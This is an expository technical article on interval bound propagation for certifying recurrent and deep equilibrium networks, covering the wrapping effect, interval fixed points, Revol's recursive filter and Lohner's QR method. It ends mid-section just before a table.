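# Iterated interval bounds in recurrent and deep equilibrium networks

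## Boxes, recurrent updates and equilibrium layers

A neural network verifier is a program that proves that a statement about a network's output holds for every input in a set. Most work in the field concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Failing to find such a change does not prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using an image of an eight. A gradient-based search of 200 steps, restarted ten times, found no allowed perturbation that caused an error, but an exhaustive search found one that made the same network classify the image as a two.

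Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the simplest ways to prove bounds on a network's outputs. It replaces every number in the network with an interval and computes the intervals after each layer from the previous set alone. An ordinary feedforward network does this once per layer. A recurrent network applies the same layer to each piece of a sequence in turn, and a deep equilibrium model applies one layer repeatedly to find a state that another application would leave unchanged, which is its output. In both, the intervals from one application are the starting point for the next, so any slack in them carries over.

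### One layer

A box is a product of intervals, one per coordinate. The box with centre c and vector r of nonnegative radii contains every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for all i. Equivalently, xᵢ = cᵢ + rᵢtᵢ, where each tᵢ varies independently over [−1, 1].

An affine layer sends x to Ax + b. Coordinate i of the result is

(Ac + b)ᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ rⱼ tⱼ.

Since the tⱼ can be chosen independently, the sum is largest when each tⱼ has magnitude rⱼ and the same sign as Aᵢⱼ, and it then equals Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ| rⱼ. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value. So the smallest box around the image has centre Ac + b and radius |A|r, where |A| contains the absolute values of the entries of A.

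The layer attains both ends of each interval in that box, so each interval is exact. The box usually contains more than the image, however, because different coordinates reach their ends at different corners of the input. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) sends the square [−1, 1]² to a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), while the rule gives the square [−2, 2]², which has twice the area. Reaching the corner (2, 2) would require x₁ = 2, which is outside the input range.

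Activation functions are easier because ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh both act on each coordinate separately and never decrease. They therefore map an interval [l, u] onto [σ(l), σ(u)], so this step adds no slack for a box. The centre and radius can change, though. For example, ReLU maps [−1, 3], with centre 1 and radius 2, to [0, 3], with centre 1.5 and radius 1.5. A program therefore switches to endpoints for the activation and back to centre and radius for the next affine layer. Gowal and colleagues point out that switching is worthwhile because the centre-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer instead of the four needed by the endpoint form. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

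### What a certificate asserts

A bound is sound if it contains every value that the network can produce from the allowed inputs. If a box contains everything that can enter a layer, and the rule for that layer is sound, the next box contains everything that can come out, so soundness carries over from layer to layer. A sound bound can still be uninformative, since the box that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity in every coordinate is sound for any network. The centre-radius rule is sound only in exact arithmetic, and Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, moved their computation from Python to a C++ interval library to control the rounding errors.

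A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest. An ℓ∞ robustness certificate of radius ε for an input x₀ of class k guarantees that the classifier picks k for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel may shift independently by up to a tenth of the full range. The allowed inputs form a box with centre x₀ and radius ε in every coordinate, so the initial interval bounds are exact.

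The verifier certifies class k if the lower end of its output interval lies above the upper end for every other class. If the interval for k overlaps another, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be fragile at x₀ or the bounds may be loose.

Some of that looseness is avoidable. Suppose one hidden unit h lies in [0, 1], the correct class has logit 3h + 1 and its only rival has logit 3h. The separate intervals, [1, 4] and [0, 3], overlap, so comparing them cannot show that the correct class wins, even though its logit is always exactly 1 higher. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by folding the last affine layer into the comparison and bounding the difference between the two logits directly from the last hidden box. Separate intervals do not record that two quantities move together, and this is the fault that matters when a layer repeats.

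### A fresh input or the same one

The recurrent update is

hₜ = σ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b).

Here hₜ is the hidden state after step t, and xₜ is the input at that step, such as a word or a frame of audio. The weights W, U and b are the same at every step. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) verifies recurrent classifiers that compute their logits from the state after the last frame. Each frame can vary within a ball of radius ε around its original value, independently of the other frames.

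For ℓ∞ balls, the rule above gives the new box at each step. Before the activation, its centre is Wc + Uxₜ + b, where xₜ here is the unperturbed frame, and its radius is |W|r plus ε times the row sums of |U|. The matrix |W| multiplies the radius at every step, and its powers can grow even when the powers of W shrink.

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) has no sequence of steps in its definition. Its hidden state is a solution z⋆ of

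z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

and a last affine layer turns z⋆ into logits. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from the observation that deep networks which reuse one layer tend to settle down, with each further application changing the state less. They proposed to solve for the limit directly, with any root-finding method, and to take the solution itself as the output. The practical attraction is memory. Training needs only the solution and none of the states on the way to it, which cut memory use by up to 88% in their language-modelling experiments.

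A solver that iterates this equation looks like a recurrent network, except that it receives the same input x at every iteration. Winston and Kolter (2020) note in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* that one could call it a recurrent network, but they avoid the name because people now expect such a network to receive a different input each time.

### Why plain iteration can fail

A DEQ equation may have no solution or more than one. With a single ReLU unit, z = ReLU(2z + 1) has none, and z = ReLU(z) has infinitely many. Even when there is a unique solution, plain iteration may not find it. The equation z = ReLU(−2z + 1) has exactly one solution, 1/3, but iterating from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever because each update overshoots the solution.

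Winston and Kolter deal with existence and uniqueness by restricting W. In their model, the monotone operator equilibrium network or monDEQ, the matrix I − W is strongly monotone, which means that for some m > 0

dᵀ(I − W)d ≥ m‖d‖² for every vector d.

With one unit, this condition becomes w ≤ 1 − m, which rules out the weights 2 and 1 from the examples but allows −2 and even −200. It limits how strongly a state can reinforce itself, without bounding negative feedback. In higher dimensions, the condition depends only on the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2, whose eigenvalues must all be at most 1 − m.

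Many layers satisfy the condition when training begins and violate it later. The monDEQ therefore builds the condition into the weights:

W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ,

where P and Q are arbitrary square matrices that training can adjust freely. To see that this works, compute dᵀ(I − W)d. The term mI contributes m‖d‖², the term PᵀP contributes ‖Pd‖², which is never negative, and Q − Qᵀ contributes nothing because dᵀQd and dᵀQᵀd are equal. The form also loses no generality. If I − W is strongly monotone with constant m, then (1 − m)I minus the symmetric part of W has no negative eigenvalue and so equals PᵀP for some P, and Q = W/2 supplies the rest. Other restrictions serve the same purpose. Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, list some that use the maximum norm, which suits boxes better.

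That leaves the overshooting. Forward-backward splitting damps the iteration:

z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)).

The name comes from operator splitting, a family of methods that Ryu and Boyd (2016) present in a uniform way in *Primer on Monotone Operator Methods*. They restate each problem as finding a zero of a monotone operator, and then as finding a fixed point of a related operator. The forward part is the linear step of length α, and the backward part here is ReLU. For other activations, the outer function changes with α. Setting α = 1 gives plain iteration.

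The damped equation has the same solutions as the original. If z solves the original equation, each positive coordinate of z equals the corresponding coordinate of Wz + Ux + b, so averaging the two leaves it unchanged. Where a coordinate of z is zero, the corresponding coordinate of Wz + Ux + b is zero or negative, so the average is too, and ReLU again returns zero. The same reasoning in reverse shows that, for any α > 0, every solution of the damped equation solves the original.

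Convergence takes one line more. Let d be the difference between two states and L the largest factor by which I − W stretches a vector. The linear step turns d into a vector whose squared length is at most

(1 − 2αm + α²L²)‖d‖²,

and ReLU never increases distances. The factor is below 1 exactly when 0 < α < 2m/L². In that range the update is a contraction, so it has one fixed point and approaches it geometrically from any start. (Winston and Kolter admit α = 2m/L² in their main text and exclude it in their appendix. At that value the factor is 1, so the appendix is the safer guide.) For the weight −2 above, m = L = 3, and any α below 2/3 works. The choice α = 1/3 reaches the solution in a single step.

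*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-dimensional example with m = 4, W with rows (−4, −1) and (1, −4), and an input for which Ux + b = (0.7, 0.3). Plain iteration from zero alternates between (0, 0) and (0.7, 0.3). With α = 0.1, the iterates go through (0.07, 0.03) and (0.102, 0.052) towards (0.1231, 0.0846), and the distance to that point roughly halves at each step. The formula allows α up to 8/26, or about 0.308. The paper gives half that, 0.1538, but 0.1 satisfies both limits.

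In trained networks L can be large and the usable α small. On a large monDEQ for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Winston and Kolter found that forward-backward splitting failed to converge for α above 0.125. Peaceman-Rachford splitting, a related method, converges for every positive α but requires inverting a matrix. The solver matters as well as the restriction on W. When Winston and Kolter trained with Broyden's method, a general root-finder that Bai and colleagues had used, every model diverged within a few epochs, including those with the monotone form of W.

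### Reachable states, computed boxes and fixed points

Let X be the set of allowed inputs. It is easy to prove something about one of the following three sets while meaning another. The reachable set at step t contains the states the iteration can reach after t steps. The computed box at step t is the box IBP returns, which contains the reachable set. The set of fixed points, Z⋆, contains the solution z⋆(x) for each x in X and does not depend on t.

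They can differ even with a single unit. An example is z = ReLU(−0.5z + x), with x anywhere in [1, 2]. Plain iteration from 0 converges to the solution z⋆(x) = 2x/3.

| Step | Reachable states, one x reused | Computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 2 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.75, 1.5] | [0.25, 2] |
| 4 | [0.625, 1.25] | [0, 1.875] |
| Limit | [0.667, 1.333] | [0, 2] |

The gap first appears at step 2. The true state there is −0.5x + x = 0.5x, but interval arithmetic computes −0.5·[1, 2] + [1, 2], treating the two occurrences of x as independent. The resulting box covers every state the solver could reach if its input could change between iterations. The boxes in the table are therefore exact for a recurrent network with the same weight and a new input from [1, 2] at each step. For example, the inputs 2, 1, 2, 1 produce the states 2, 0, 2, 0. For the equilibrium model,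 whose input is fixed, the limiting box is three times as wide as the true range.

DEQ verification needs only Z⋆, because the logits depend on x only through z⋆(x), whatever states the solver passes through to reach it. Müller and colleagues base their method on this. They object to standard program analysis because it encloses every state that a loop passes through, and so must include states that no output depends on. In the example, the loop's states range from 0 to 2, while Z⋆ ranges only from 2/3 to 4/3.

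A sound box for a particular step proves nothing about Z⋆. For example, the box [1, 2] is correct for step 1 but does not contain the fixed point 2/3. A proof about Z⋆ requires an argument about the limit, for instance finding a box that the interval update maps to itself, as it does [0, 2] here. Such a box exists only under conditions on W.

When each input has exactly one fixed point, as in a monDEQ, Z⋆ does not depend on the solver, α or the starting state, so a verifier can use a different solver from the one that runs the network. An ordinary DEQ may have several fixed points for the same x, in which case two solvers can return different classes. Even for a monDEQ, the certificate applies to the exact fixed point, but a solver stops slightly short of it. During training, Winston and Kolter stopped theirs once successive states differed by 1% or less. A certificate with a very thin margin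 could therefore hold for z⋆ but fail for the state the solver returns.

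## A stable linear filter whose boxes grow without limit

Without its activation function, a repeated layer is an affine iteration, xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + b, and short formulas describe both its true states and its boxes. Take b = 0 and let A be the matrix that rotates the plane by 45° and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9. Its rows are (0.636, −0.636) and (0.636, 0.636), with 0.636 ≈ 0.9/√2. Each step shortens every vector by a tenth, so every starting point spirals toward the origin.

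The initial set is the square [−1, 1]², which has radius 1 in both coordinates. One step turns it into a tilted square whose corners lie on the axes, at distance 0.9√2 ≈ 1.27 from the origin. The smallest box around the tilted square has radius 1.27, and IBP computes exactly this box. After the second step, the true set has turned by another 45°, so its sides line up with the axes again, and its radius is 0.81. IBP instead applies the second step to the whole box of radius 1.27, including corners that no true state reaches, and returns a box of radius 1.62.

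| Step | Radius of the smallest box around the true set | Radius of the computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.62 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 6.89 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 124 |

Every two steps multiply the true radius by 0.81 and the computed one by 1.62. This growth in the computed radius is due to the wrapping effect. Each box includes points outside the true set, and the next step maps those points too and encloses the result in another box. Exact arithmetic gives the same numbers, so rounding is not the cause. Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, credits the numerical analyst Rudolf Lohner with showing how widespread the effect is. Lohner's examples include solvers for differential equations, difference equations, triangular linear systems and automatic differentiation.

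### Powers of A and powers of |A|

Two states that initially differ by d differ by Aⁿd after n steps. If the starting box has radius vector r, the smallest box around the true set at step n has radius |Aⁿ|r, by the one-layer rule applied to Aⁿ. IBP instead applies the rule with A at each of the n steps and gets a radius of |A|ⁿr.

The matrices |Aⁿ| and |A|ⁿ differ in whether absolute values are taken after or before multiplying. Each entry of A² is a sum of products, one for each intermediate coordinate through which a change can pass, and products of opposite sign cancel. In the rotation example, the top left entry of A² is 0.405 − 0.405 = 0, while the same entry of |A|² is 0.405 + 0.405 = 0.81. In general, every entry of |Aⁿ| is at most the corresponding entry of |A|ⁿ. The two matrices are equal when A has no negative entries, because then nothing can cancel.

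The powers of a matrix shrink to zero exactly when its spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The true states therefore converge from every starting point when ρ(A) < 1, but the box radii shrink from every starting box only when ρ(|A|) < 1. The second condition is stricter because ρ(A) never exceeds ρ(|A|), and for some matrices the states converge while the boxes do not. The rotation is one of these matrices, with ρ(A) = 0.9 and ρ(|A|) ≈ 1.27.

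Rescaling the coordinates does not stop the growth. It replaces A by DAD⁻¹ for a diagonal matrix D with positive entries, and |DAD⁻¹| = D|A|D⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as |A|. A long thin box therefore grows without limit, just as a square one does. A change of coordinates can help only if it mixes the axes, as Lohner's moving coordinates do.

### Revol's filter

Revol's example comes from signal processing. It is a recursive filter, in which each output depends on the two previous outputs as well as on the input signal u:

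xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + 0.047(uₙ₋₂ + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ).

The first output is 0, the second lies in [1, 1.1], and every input lies in [9.95, 10.05]. With the last two outputs as the state, the filter is an affine iteration whose matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−0.9, 1.8). Its eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 0.3i, so ρ(A) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949 and the filter is stable. Replacing −0.9 by 0.9 gives |A|, whose larger eigenvalue is about 2.208.

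Revol ran the filter with random inputs from the allowed range. The output overshoots to 22.5 at step 10, falls to 9.2 at step 20, and settles near 14 after more swings. This agrees with a hand calculation for a constant input of 10, where the equilibrium satisfies x = 1.8x − 0.9x + 1.41, so x = 14.1.

With intervals in place of numbers, the width of the output follows the same recursion except that the minus sign has become a plus:

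wₙ = 1.8wₙ₋₁ + 0.9wₙ₋₂ + 0.0141.

| Step | Output, random inputs | Width of the computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.32 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 13.60 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 22.46 | 117 |
| 20 | 9.15 | 3.2 × 10⁵ |
| 50 | 15.03 | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 14.09 | 1.1 × 10³³ |
| 500 | 14.08 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

The intervals are sound at every step, and their midpoints follow the correct trajectory because they satisfy the original recursion, including its minus sign. But by step 10 the interval runs from about −36 to 81, which is too wide to be of much use for bounding an output of 22.

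Revol also recovers a narrow range for this filter by running it four times, once for each combination of the end values of the second output and of u. The four runs stay within roughly 1% of each other. Each run holds u at 9.95 or 10.05 throughout, but the filter as first described allows each uₙ to vary separately. An input that switches between the two values about every ten steps, in time with the filter's own oscillation, pushes the output further. Summing the filter's responses to single inputs gives a limiting range of about 13.8 to 14.4, compared with 14.03 to 14.17 for constant inputs. Both ranges are far narrower than the interval width of 10³³. Running every corner is impractical for large problems, since Revol counts 4ᵈ corners in dimension d.

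### When a limiting box exists

Suppose that b ranges over a box with radius vector β. The computed radii then follow rₙ₊₁ = |A|rₙ + β, and an interval fixed point, meaning a box that the interval update maps to itself, must satisfy

r = |A|r + β.

Otto Mayer settled the main case in a thesis of 1968. As Alefeld and Mayer (2005), in *Enclosing Solutions of Singular Interval Systems Iteratively*, restate his theorem, the boxes converge to one and the same limit from every starting box exactly when ρ(|A|) < 1. (The later Mayer is Günter Mayer, who extended the theory with several co-authors.) The limit contains every solution of x = Ax + b for b in the given box. Its radius comes from substituting the equation into itself repeatedly:

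r = β + |A|β + |A|²β + … = (I − |A|)⁻¹β.

Its centre is (I − A)⁻¹c, where c is the centre of the box for b. *On an Expression for the Midpoint and the Radius of the Product* (Mayer, 2012) treats the harder problem in which the entries of A are also intervals. The centre and radius can then depend on each other, and an explicit formula exists only for some cases.

At ρ(|A|) = 1 and above, the cleanest results assume that |A| is irreducible, which means that every coordinate influences every other, directly or through a chain of others. Such a matrix has a row vector wᵀ with all entries positive and wᵀ|A| = ρ(|A|)wᵀ. Multiplying the fixed-point equation by wᵀ gives

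(1 − ρ(|A|)) wᵀr = wᵀβ.

If ρ(|A|) = 1, the left side is zero, so wᵀβ = 0. Since w is positive and β has no negative entries, β must be zero, so an interval fixed point can exist only if b is known exactly. Scaling the 45° rotation by 1/√2 instead of 0.9 gives an example. The true states converge quickly, since ρ(A) ≈ 0.71. But a square box keeps the same radius at every step if b is known exactly, and its radius grows by β at every step if b has radius β in both coordinates.

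When b is a single vector, there can be a whole family of interval fixed points, one inside another. The one that the iteration reaches then depends on where it started. Alefeld and Mayer (2004), in *On Singular Interval Systems*, computed this for a five-by-five grid on which each new value is the average of its four neighbours plus a constant. Boxes of radius 1 led to a limit of radius 1, and boxes of radius 1.5 to a limit of radius 1.5, up to rounding. Convergence can also fail outright at this threshold. With the single coefficient −1 and b = 0, the interval [−1, 0] turns into [0, 1] and back again without end. (Revol's summary of the case says that the fixed interval has nonzero width. The family in fact also includes single points.)

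If ρ(|A|) > 1, the left side of the equation is zero or negative and the right side is zero or positive, so both are zero and r = 0. Mayer and Warnke, in *On the Shape of the Limit of the Total Step Method*, state the same conclusion for interval matrices, that any fixed box must be a single point. Such a point is no use to a verifier, because it requires b to be known exactly and a starting box of any positive width grows away from it.

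Irreducibility matters here, as Mayer shows with a two-coordinate example in which the first coordinate doubles at each step and the second obeys y = [0, ½]y + [0, ½]. Although ρ(|A|) = 2, there is exactly one interval fixed point, with 0 in the first coordinate and [0, 1] in the second. The coordinates do not interact, so the unstable first coordinate can stay at 0 while the second has a proper interval, but any error in the first would still double at each step.

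For a network with the update z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is ReLU or tanh, the condition ρ(|W|) < 1 still guarantees one limiting box, because these activations never widen an interval. The condition is no longer necessary, because an activation can narrow an interval. For example, z = ReLU(−2z + 1) has |W| = 2, but its interval update maps [0, 1] to itself.

### Slack from wrapping and slack from a reused input

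Even when the limiting box exists, it can be much wider than the set it encloses. To see why, we write the input separately from the state, as xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + Buₙ, where every uₙ lies in a box with radius vector ε. If ρ(A) < 1, the effect of the starting state dies out, and in the limit the state is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by a matrix AⁱB.

If a fresh input arrives at every step, as in a recurrent network, the inputs can all take their worst values separately. The exact radius of each coordinate is then given by

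Σ |AⁱB| ε, summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

If the same unknown u enters at every step, as in a DEQ, its contributions add up before anything is maximized. The limit is (I − A)⁻¹Bu, and the exact radius is

|(I − A)⁻¹B| ε, which equals |Σ AⁱB| ε.

The computed box, when it exists, has radius

(I − |A|)⁻¹|B| ε, which equals Σ |A|ⁱ|B| ε.

Treating a reused input as fresh moves the absolute value inside the sum over time, which turns the second formula into the first. A push at one step can then no longer cancel an opposite push from the same input at another step. Wrapping also moves the absolute value inside the matrix products, which gives the third formula, so influences that reach a coordinate by different routes can no longer cancel either.

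The table gives these limiting radii for four updates. For the rotations, B is the identity and each input coordinate has radius 1. For the filter, u has radius 0.05, and the fresh-input column treats each sum of three inputs as one independent quantity, as Revol's interval program does.

| Update | Exact, one reused input | Exact, fresh inputs | Computed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight −0.5, input radius 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
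| 45° rotation scaled by 0.6 | 1.96 | 2.89 | 6.60 |
| 45° rotation scaled by 0.9 | 1.86 | 11.96 | none |
| Revol's filter | 0.07 | 0.28 | none |

The first row is the earlier one-unit example, z = ReLU(−0.5z + x) with x in [1, 2], where ReLU never changes its input. With one coordinate there is only one route, so |Aⁱ| = |A|ⁱ. Wrapping therefore adds nothing, and all the slack comes from the reused input. In the second row, replacing the one reused input with fresh ones multiplies the radius by about 1.5, and wrapping multiplies it by a further 2.3.

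The third row matters most for equilibrium models. If a verifier lets the input change between iterations, it could remove wrapping completely and still end up with a radius of 11.96, more than six times the true one. Better shapes than boxes fix this only if they record how the state depends on the input. Otherwise, the proof has to address the equilibrium directly.

### Bounding several steps at once

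Signs cancel inside a matrix product, so one remedy is to multiply first and take absolute values afterwards. Composing k steps gives

xₙ₊ₖ = Aᵏxₙ + (I + A + … + Aᵏ⁻¹)b

when b stays the same. The box for every k-th state then follows |Aᵏ| in place of |A|, and it converges if ρ(|Aᵏ|) < 1. For a stable A, some k always works, because Aᵏ tends to zero and its absolute values go with it. For the rotation scaled by 0.9, k = 2 is enough, since A² is a quarter turn scaled by 0.81 and a quarter turn maps boxes to boxes.

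Revol's filter needs a longer block. The smallest k that works is 10, about half an oscillation, with ρ(|A¹⁰|) ≈ 0.78, whereas ten ordinary steps multiply the width by nearly 3,000. If b can vary from step to step, the formula has to apply |I|, |A|, …, |Aᵏ⁻¹| separately to b's radius and add the results. This gives limiting radii of 0.37 and 0.59 for the filter's two state coordinates. The coordinates are consecutive outputs, and the exact radius of both is 0.28. Blocks of thirty steps reduce the computed radii to 0.30 and 0.40. If b is the same throughout, adding the matrices before taking absolute values also removes part of the slack from the reused input.

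The k-step method is also fast. Revol tested it on matrices of dimension 10 and 100 with ρ(A) < 1 < ρ(|A|). In one setting at dimension 100, it took 0.0046 seconds, compared with 0.0163 seconds for plain interval iteration, because it computes only every k-th state. Searching for k added little time. Still, Revol calls the method "totally ad hoc". It skips the states in between, which need separate bounds if they matter, and k has to be large when A is barely stable. The method also requires the k steps to form a single affine map, which they do not if there is a ReLU between them, because the coordinates that ReLU sets to zero depend on the state.

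A more general remedy is to keep the linear dependence between coordinates instead of multiplying the steps out beforehand. Affine arithmetic does this by writing every quantity as a linear expression in shared unknowns that each range over [−1, 1]. The set of states is then a zonotope, the image of a cube under an affine map, and a linear step transforms it exactly. Goubault and Putot (2008), in *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis*, prove that their version reaches finite, precise bounds for stable linear recursive filters of any order. In practice, each step can add new unknowns for fresh inputs and rounding errors, so a program must either carry a growing number of them or merge some and accept looser bounds. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously computed orbits of dynamical systems without the wrapping effect*, controls this tradeoff through the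 order of the zonotopes, and allowing higher orders makes the wrapping effect as small as desired.

In Revol's experiments with a standard affine arithmetic package, the bounds converged at dimension 10, but at dimension 100 they held for a while and then grew exponentially like the others. Revol traces this growth to the small noise terms, so the treatment of small errors can matter a great deal. The package also took over 70 seconds on problems that plain intervals finished in under 0.02 seconds. These results do not contradict Goubault and Putot's theorem, which applies to a particular abstract domain and a particular way of iterating in it.

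### Random orthogonal layers

The rotation and the filter each have two coordinates, and wider layers leave more room for cancellation. Krukowski and colleagues calculate how much a box grows in a typical wide linear layer. They use a random orthogonal matrix, a rotation or reflection that preserves every length, because they consider this a natural way to initialize a deep network.

Let the dimension be n and the input box have radius 1 in every coordinate. The new radius of coordinate i is the sum of the absolute values in row i. Each row of a random orthogonal matrix is a random vector of length 1, so its n entries have typical size 1/√n and their absolute values add up to order √n. For large n, the average sum is close to √(2n/π), about 80% of √n, the largest possible for a vector of length 1. The spread around this average stays bounded as n grows, so nearly all coordinates get nearly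 the same radius. The paper gives the limiting variance as 1 + 1/π, but a direct calculation gives 1 − 3/π, or about 0.05, which means the radii are even closer to equal.

Because the radii come out almost equal, the next layer starts from another nearly cubical box and multiplies its radius by the same factor. After k layers the computed radius is about (2n/π)^(k/2). The true set has not grown, since a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, and the smallest box around the set has radius about √(2n/π) for any k. For n = 100 the factor is about 8 per layer, so ten layers give a computed radius of about 10⁹ for a set that fits in a box of radius about 8.

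The theorem covers only linear maps. A ReLU between the layers can cut intervals at zero and slow the growth, and trained weights may not resemble random ones. The calculation also applies to a linear layer that repeats. Let A = sU, where U is a random orthogonal matrix and s is between 0 and 1. The true iteration always converges. Each row of |A| sums to about s√(2n/π), and the spectral radius of a matrix without negative entries lies between its smallest and largest row sums, so ρ(|A|) is also about s√(2n/π). The boxes therefore converge only if s is below about √(π/(2n)), which is 0.125 at n = 100 and 0.04 at n = 1,000.

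## Lohner's moving coordinates, from the filter to ReLU networks

A box grows under a rotation because each new box must line up with the original axes. If the axes turn with the set, a rotated square is still a box. Rudolf Lohner used this idea in a method for enclosing the solutions of differential equations, where a time step takes the place of multiplication by the matrix A.

The method describes the states at step n as

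cₙ + Bₙy, with y in a box centred at zero.

The point cₙ is the centre, and the columns of the matrix Bₙ are the current axes. Let rₙ be the radius vector of the box for y, and let β be the radius vector of b. The centre follows the ordinary iteration. One step turns Bₙy into ABₙy and adds the uncertainty in b. Rewriting the result in new axes Bₙ₊₁ gives

rₙ₊₁ = |Bₙ₊₁⁻¹ABₙ| rₙ + |Bₙ₊₁⁻¹| β.

This is sound for any invertible Bₙ₊₁, but the tightness of the bounds depends on how the next axes are chosen. Keeping B = I at every step gives back the |A| recursion, which made the boxes for Revol's filter explode.

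### Carrying the whole parallelepiped

The obvious choice is Bₙ₊₁ = ABₙ, so that A transforms the axes in the same way as the states. The first matrix in the recursion is then the identity. If b has a known value, r never changes and the description is exact at every step, however large ρ(|A|) is. The set is a parallelepiped, a box in slanted coordinates.

The bounds can become very loose when b has some width, because each step then has to enlarge the slanted shape to cover a small upright box. Take the matrix A with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). It shrinks the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 0.9 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 0.5. After n steps, the starting square has become a rhombus that is 1.8ⁿ times as long as it is wide. To cover an error of radius β across its narrow direction, the rhombus has to grow in proportion along its long one. The error from step n alone then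 adds 1.8ⁿβ to the radius of the bounds on x, which is 357β at step 10 and about 127,000β at step 20. With plain boxes, the radius tends to only 10β, because A has no negative entries.

Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, describe the excess as spikes at the sharp corners of the enclosing parallelepiped. They note that the method works well only if all eigenvalues of A have the same magnitude. Otherwise the columns of Bₙ all turn towards the dominant eigenvector, Bₙ becomes nearly singular, and the program eventually cannot invert it with guaranteed error bounds. They consider this breakdown typical.

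### The QR method

Lohner's remedy is to keep the axes perpendicular. Every matrix can be written as a product QR, where Q is orthogonal and R is upper triangular (zero below the diagonal). The method starts from Q₀ = I and repeats the following step, where b now stands for the deviation from its centre.

1. Multiply A by the current axes and factor the product, AQₙ = Qₙ₊₁Rₙ₊₁.
2. Update the box by yₙ₊₁ = Rₙ₊₁yₙ + Qₙ₊₁ᵀb. Its radius becomes |Rₙ₊₁|rₙ + |Qₙ₊₁ᵀ|β.
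3. If someone needs bounds on x, compute them as the centre plus or minus |AQₙ|rₙ + β. These bounds are output only, and the next step starts from y.

Q₁ is orthogonal, so its inverse is its transpose and it cannot become singular. Its columns come from orthogonalizing the columns of A in order, which keeps the direction of the first column. Lohner therefore sorts the columns of A from longest to shortest before factoring, so that the new box has an edge parallel to the longest edge of the parallelepiped.

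The program has to compute the product Rₙ₊₁ = Qₙ₊₁ᵀAQₙ before applying it to the box. For the 45° rotation scaled by 0.9, this product is 0.9 times the identity, so the radius shrinks by a tenth per step, as the true set does. Applying Qₙ, A and Qₙ₊₁ᵀ to the box one after another would enclose the result in a new box three times and multiply the radius by 1.8 per step.

The filter's matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (−0.9, 1.8), gives a less tidy case over two steps. We start from the square of radius 1 and take b as known. The first factorization gives Q₁, a quarter turn with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and R₁, with rows (0.9, −1.8) and (0, 1). Applying |R₁| to (1, 1) gives the new radius, (2.7, 1). So far, this is the plain box with its coordinates swapped.

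For the second step, AQ₁ has rows (−1, 0) and (−1.8, −0.9). Its factors are Q₂ with rows (−0.486, 0.874) and (−0.874, −0.486), and R₂ with rows (2.059, 0.787) and (0, 0.437). The radius becomes

(2.059 × 2.7 + 0.787 × 1, 0.437 × 1) = (6.35, 0.44).

The result is a long thin rectangle of area 11, tilted to follow the set, which has area 3.2. The plain box has area 62. At this step, both methods give the same bounds on x, with radii 2.7 and 5.76. One step later, the bound on the newest output has radius 12.8 with plain boxes and 7.9 with the QR method. The exact radius is 4.7.

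### Why the triangular factor helps

Taking absolute values of a triangular matrix's entries cannot raise its spectral radius, because its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. This is the advantage of |R| over |A|. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, add that the repeated factorization is simultaneous iteration, a known algorithm for computing eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues of an invertible A have distinct magnitudes, ρ(|Rₙ|) therefore tends to ρ(A), the growth rate of the true states. For the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), the axes settle on the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), Rₙ tends to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and the wrapping stops.

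The case is harder when the dominant eigenvalues are a complex pair, as in the filter. The axes never converge, and Nedialkov and Jackson find only that ρ(|Rₙ|) is at least ρ(A) and keeps oscillating. For the filter, it ranges between about 0.95 and 2.2, so some steps more than double the box.

If the program factors in a fixed column order and works in exact arithmetic, the QR method still keeps the widths bounded for every stable A (ρ(A) < 1), whereas plain boxes need ρ(|A|) < 1. The product of the factors from step k + 1 to step n is Qₙᵀ Aⁿ⁻ᵏ Qₖ. Its diagonal entries are at most the norm of Aⁿ⁻ᵏ in absolute value, and that norm shrinks geometrically. Off-diagonal entries carry width only from one coordinate to an earlier one, which can happen at most d − 1 times in dimension d. They therefore contribute at most a power of n, which the geometric decay eventually outweighs.

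An interval enclosure can stay bounded without being tight. The table shows the recursion applied to Revol's filter with its original uncertainties, which are a width of 0.1 in the second output and 0.0141 in each new input term.

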